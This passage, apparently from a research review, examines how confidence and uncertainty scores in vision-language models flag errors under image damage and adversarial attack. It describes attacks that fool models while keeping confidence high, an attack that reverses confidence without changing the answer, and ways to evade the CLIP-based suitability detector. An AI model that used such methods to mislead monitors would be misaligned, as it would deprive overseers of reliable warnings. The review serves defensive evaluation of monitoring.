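An average of token probabilities can be a very poor warning of failure, as the invented captions from the discussion of entropy show. If the model always writes its most probable token, the correct caption scores about 0.81, because several equally good synonyms split the probability. The loop and the unstable false caption both score 0.96 and the stable false caption scores 0.99, so a monitor that withheld the least confident output would withhold the only correct one.

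### Which score should react to which failure

The table below is reasoning from how each failure works. Nobody appears to have tested these predictions on adversarial images sorted by failure type.

| Failure | Average token probability | Agreement between answers | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | High if the reply is a stock phrase | High if the same claim returns | Read the reply |
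| Ignoring the image | High if one answer is much more common | High, since the image makes no difference | Repeat with a blank image |
| Language switching | Low at the first foreign token, if a flat distribution caused the switch | High if the translations agree | Identify the language |
| Collapse | High, since repeated tokens are predictable | Low if each answer breaks down differently | Search for repetition |
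| Delusional output | Low at the invented details, if at all | Low if the scene varies, high if it is stable | Compare the answer with the picture |
| Subtle error | Low at the wrong detail, if at all | Low if the model is guessing the detail | Ask about the detail separately |

Stated confidence is harder to predict. A model stuck in a loop may never write a number, while one that describes a non-existent soccer match may write whatever number usually follows a fluent description. A probe could in principle learn to recognise any of these failures, but only if its training examples included them.

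A confidence score adds little for blindness, language switching and exact loops, since a program can recognise them from the text. A reliable score would help most with delusional output and subtle errors.

### Stated confidence on damaged photos

Borszukovszki and colleagues tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on photos with random noise, blur or JPEG compression, each at five levels. They asked 36 easy questions and 29 hard ones, requested a confidence score with every answer, and checked the answers by hand.

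On the easy questions, the models' average confidence was higher than their accuracy for every type of damage. As the images got worse, accuracy fell but confidence stayed fairly stable. For example, GPT-4 Vision correctly found a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With some noise added, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence. On the hard questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened for all three types of damage.

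The models sometimes declined to answer, and the accuracy and confidence figures exclude those cases. GPT-4 Vision refused blurred images much more often than the other two models and was also better calibrated on them. This suggests that refusing can prevent some confident errors, although on noisy images the three models refused about equally often and still differed in calibration. Gemini also refused eight times on safety grounds even though none of the pictures was explicit, so natural damage to an image can apparently trigger a safety refusal.

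These models are old and the question sets are small. Ferdous tested two small models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Because both are open, Ferdous could compare their stated confidence with their token probabilities. The models were shown 100 photos of food and picked the name of each food from four options. Ferdous then repeated the test with six types of image damage, each at three levels of severity.

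Qwen's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. SmolVLM usually named the dish without stating a confidence. The table gives the AUROC for separating Qwen's right answers from its wrong ones.

| Photos | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
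| Moderately low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Very low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The AUROC of 0.92 on clean images is weak evidence because, with 99% accuracy on 100 photos, it depends on how a single error ranked. The results for motion blur and moderately low light are better evidence because they involve seven or eight errors each, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores don't overlap. Qwen's token probabilities seem to contain information about its errors that its stated confidence lacks. For SmolVLM, token probability was less reliable, and several of its results could be due to chance.

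In very low light, Qwen did no better than guessing, but its average stated confidence fell by only 0.029 and its average token probability by 0.057. Token probability was also no longer clearly better than chance at identifying the model's errors. This is the condition where both scores failed, and it is the closest in the study to an attack that destroys the picture's content. But low light is natural damage, and an attack could affect the scores differently.

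Recalibration on clean images can make such failures worse. Ferdous used temperature scaling, which sharpens or flattens all confidences by the same factor. Qwen was right on 99% of the clean photos but its confidence was about 90%, so the scaling raised it to roughly 99%. This reduced the ECE on clean photos from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it in very low light from 0.650 to 0.756.

### Agreement between answers

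Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, measure agreement by making five slightly blurred copies of the image and pairing each with a reworded version of the question. The model answers all five pairs, and the score is the semantic entropy of its answers. A score above 1 marks the original answer as a likely hallucination. With natural logarithms, five answers that split three, one and one by meaning score 0.95, which is below the threshold, while a split of two, two and one scores 1.05 and is flagged.

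VL-Uncertainty beat ordinary semantic entropy in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-Vet, a set of 218 open-ended questions, it classified 82.1% of answers correctly, compared with 72.5% for semantic entropy. But this accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. On LLaVA-Bench, GAVIE, an older method that has another model grade the answers, classified only 15% of the same model's answers correctly. Reversing all of GAVIE's verdicts would have given 85%, slightly better than VL-Uncertainty's 83.3%. VL-Uncertainty's results also depend on its settings. Narrowing the range of blur reduced the 82.1% to 74.3%, and using a different model to reword the questions reduced it to as little as 50.9%.

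*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) retested the method on questions blind people had asked about their own photos. The test set had 150 clear cases, 150 with a poor image, 150 with a poor question and 122 where the image and question didn't fit together, mostly because the question could refer to several things in the picture. AUROC here measures how well a score separates the problem cases from the clear ones, regardless of whether the answers are right. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

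| Score | Poor image | Poor question | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy, sampled as in VL-Uncertainty | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| BICR, a trained probe | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

VL-Uncertainty did no better than semantic entropy with the same sampling settings, so blurring the images and rewording the questions added nothing here. The two rows for semantic entropy come from separate runs, and the large gap between them shows how much the settings matter. The probe was the best at detecting poor images but barely beat chance when the image and question didn't match, so a score that detects one source of uncertainty can miss another.

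Some scores that seemed to work may mostly have been detecting refusals, and a simple check for refusals would have caught many of the same cases. Gemma 4 12B declined to answer 71% of the questions with poor images but only 3% of those with clear ones. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. When Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the AUROC of the best sampling-based score fell to 0.67 for Gemma and 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

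The researchers also deliberately damaged clean inputs, with changes such as blur, noise, typos and ambiguous wording, and checked whether three sampling-based scores rose more often than resampling alone would explain. They did in 117 of 168 tests with altered images, 61 of 120 with altered questions and 16 of 40 that altered how the image and question fit together. This is only a moderate success rate for images, and the scores were even worse at identifying which answers the damage had made wrong. On computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, the rise in a score separated newly wrong answers from the rest with a median AUROC of 0.60. The score's level after the damage did somewhat better, at 0.69.

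None of this damage was adversarial. Checking whether a model's answers agree across blurred copies of an image might work better against some attacks, because blurring can weaken a perturbation. If the model describes the original website when given a slightly blurred copy of an adversarial image, but a soccer match when given a less blurred one, the disagreement is a useful warning. But if the attack survives the blur, the model may describe the same false scene for every copy, and the score will then give no warning. VL-Uncertainty's tests included no adversarial images, so this is a guess.

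### Confidence under attack

The clearest evidence on adversarial images comes from CLIP used as a classifier, where it picks a label from a list instead of writing text. Lu and colleagues found that CLIP is often more confident about attacked images than about clean ones, even though it gets nearly all of the attacked ones wrong. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, cut CLIP's average accuracy over 16 datasets from 64.5% to 0.5% with changes of at most 1/255. A monitor that looked for low confidence would have missed many of these errors, and might have rated them as more reliable than correct answers.

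Attacks that aim for a wrong label can leave confidence high, because they only need to push the correct label's score below that of another label. The confusion attack of Hoscilowicz and Janicki maximises entropy, so it should lower confidence, at least at the first token. Whether a score falls or rises may therefore depend on the attacker's objective, which isn't a concern with natural damage.

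In tests with AutoAttack at 2/255, UCAT, the retraining method of Lu and colleagues, had the lowest expected calibration error and the highest accuracy of the retraining methods, and its uncertainty estimates were better at identifying errors. But the version trained at 1/255 averaged 54.2% accuracy on clean images, about ten points below the original CLIP. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.6%, so it still mislabeled most attacked images. AutoAttack is also designed only to change the label, so the results don't show how reliable UCAT's uncertainty estimates would be under an attack that targeted them.

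An August 2026 study found that altering an image can also reverse a model's confidence without changing its answer. A monitor could then release a wrong answer because its confidence score was high, or withhold a correct one because its score was low.

### Checking the image outside the answering model

A system can avoid relying on the model's own confidence by checking separately whether the picture suits the question. Miah and colleagues do this with a method called TC-LIA, which uses a separate copy of CLIP. It first rejects blank images by their pixel statistics. For the others, it compares the question's vector with the vectors of the image patches at each of the encoder's 32 layers and averages the ten best matches per layer. The final score is

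$$\mathrm{IAS} = 0.50\,f_{\cos} + 0.25\,\bar s_{\text{late}} + 0.15\,\Delta_{\text{gain}} + 0.10\,\beta_{\text{slope}}$$

where $f_{\cos}$ is CLIP's ordinary similarity between the whole image and the question, $\bar s_{\text{late}}$ is the average match in the later half of the layers, $\Delta_{\text{gain}}$ is how much that exceeds the earlier half, and $\beta_{\text{slope}}$ is the trend over all layers. If the score is too low, the system declines to answer.

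Without a detector, the 14 models had mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%, measured as a share of all 19,004 records in the benchmark. TC-LIA reduced the rate to 7.5%, or one in ten of the unsuitable images. Adding the model's own judgement of the image and a trained classifier gave rates between 5.9% and 7.2%. (The comparison is a little loose. The first figures come from a judge that looked for signs of doubt in the replies, and the later ones count the detector's mistakes.)

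The detector also rejects many valid questions. TC-LIA classified 83.5% of the records correctly. Mirages account for 7.5 of the remaining 16.5 percentage points, and nearly all the rest must be suitable images that it rejected. Only a quarter of the records had a suitable image, so TC-LIA rejected roughly a third of those images. By the same calculation, the fuller version rejected between a fifth and a little over a third, depending on the model.

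Confidence scores did much worse at this task. The next table gives the AUROC for separating suitable images from unsuitable ones. The methods ran on different subsets of the benchmark, so small differences in AUROC mean little.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Agreement between answers to reworded questions | 0.550 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.606 |
| The model's own classification of the image | 0.824 |
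| TC-LIA with the check for blank images | 0.880 |
| Probe of the model's hidden states | 0.903 |
| Plain image–question similarity from SigLIP, another encoder, with the same check | 0.908 |
| TC-LIA with the model's judgement and a trained classifier | 0.918 |

Semantic entropy does poorly because a model can repeatedly invent the same answer. The SigLIP result suggests that much of the benefit comes from simply comparing the image with the question, and less from following that comparison through the layers. Mismatched images are still hard to detect when they come from the same field as the question. On one set of chest X-ray questions, the TC-LIA score was no better than chance at detecting that the X-ray belonged to a different question.

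The benchmark contains no adversarial images, so these results don't show how well the detector would work against an attacker. An attack could get past the detector by misleading CLIP, which it relies on and which small perturbations can fool. The detector could also work correctly and still miss the attack, because it checks only whether the picture suits the question. A photo of a red bus with a small adversarial perturbation still shows a bus, so the detector would correctly let through a question about the bus's colour, and the attacked model could then answer "blue".
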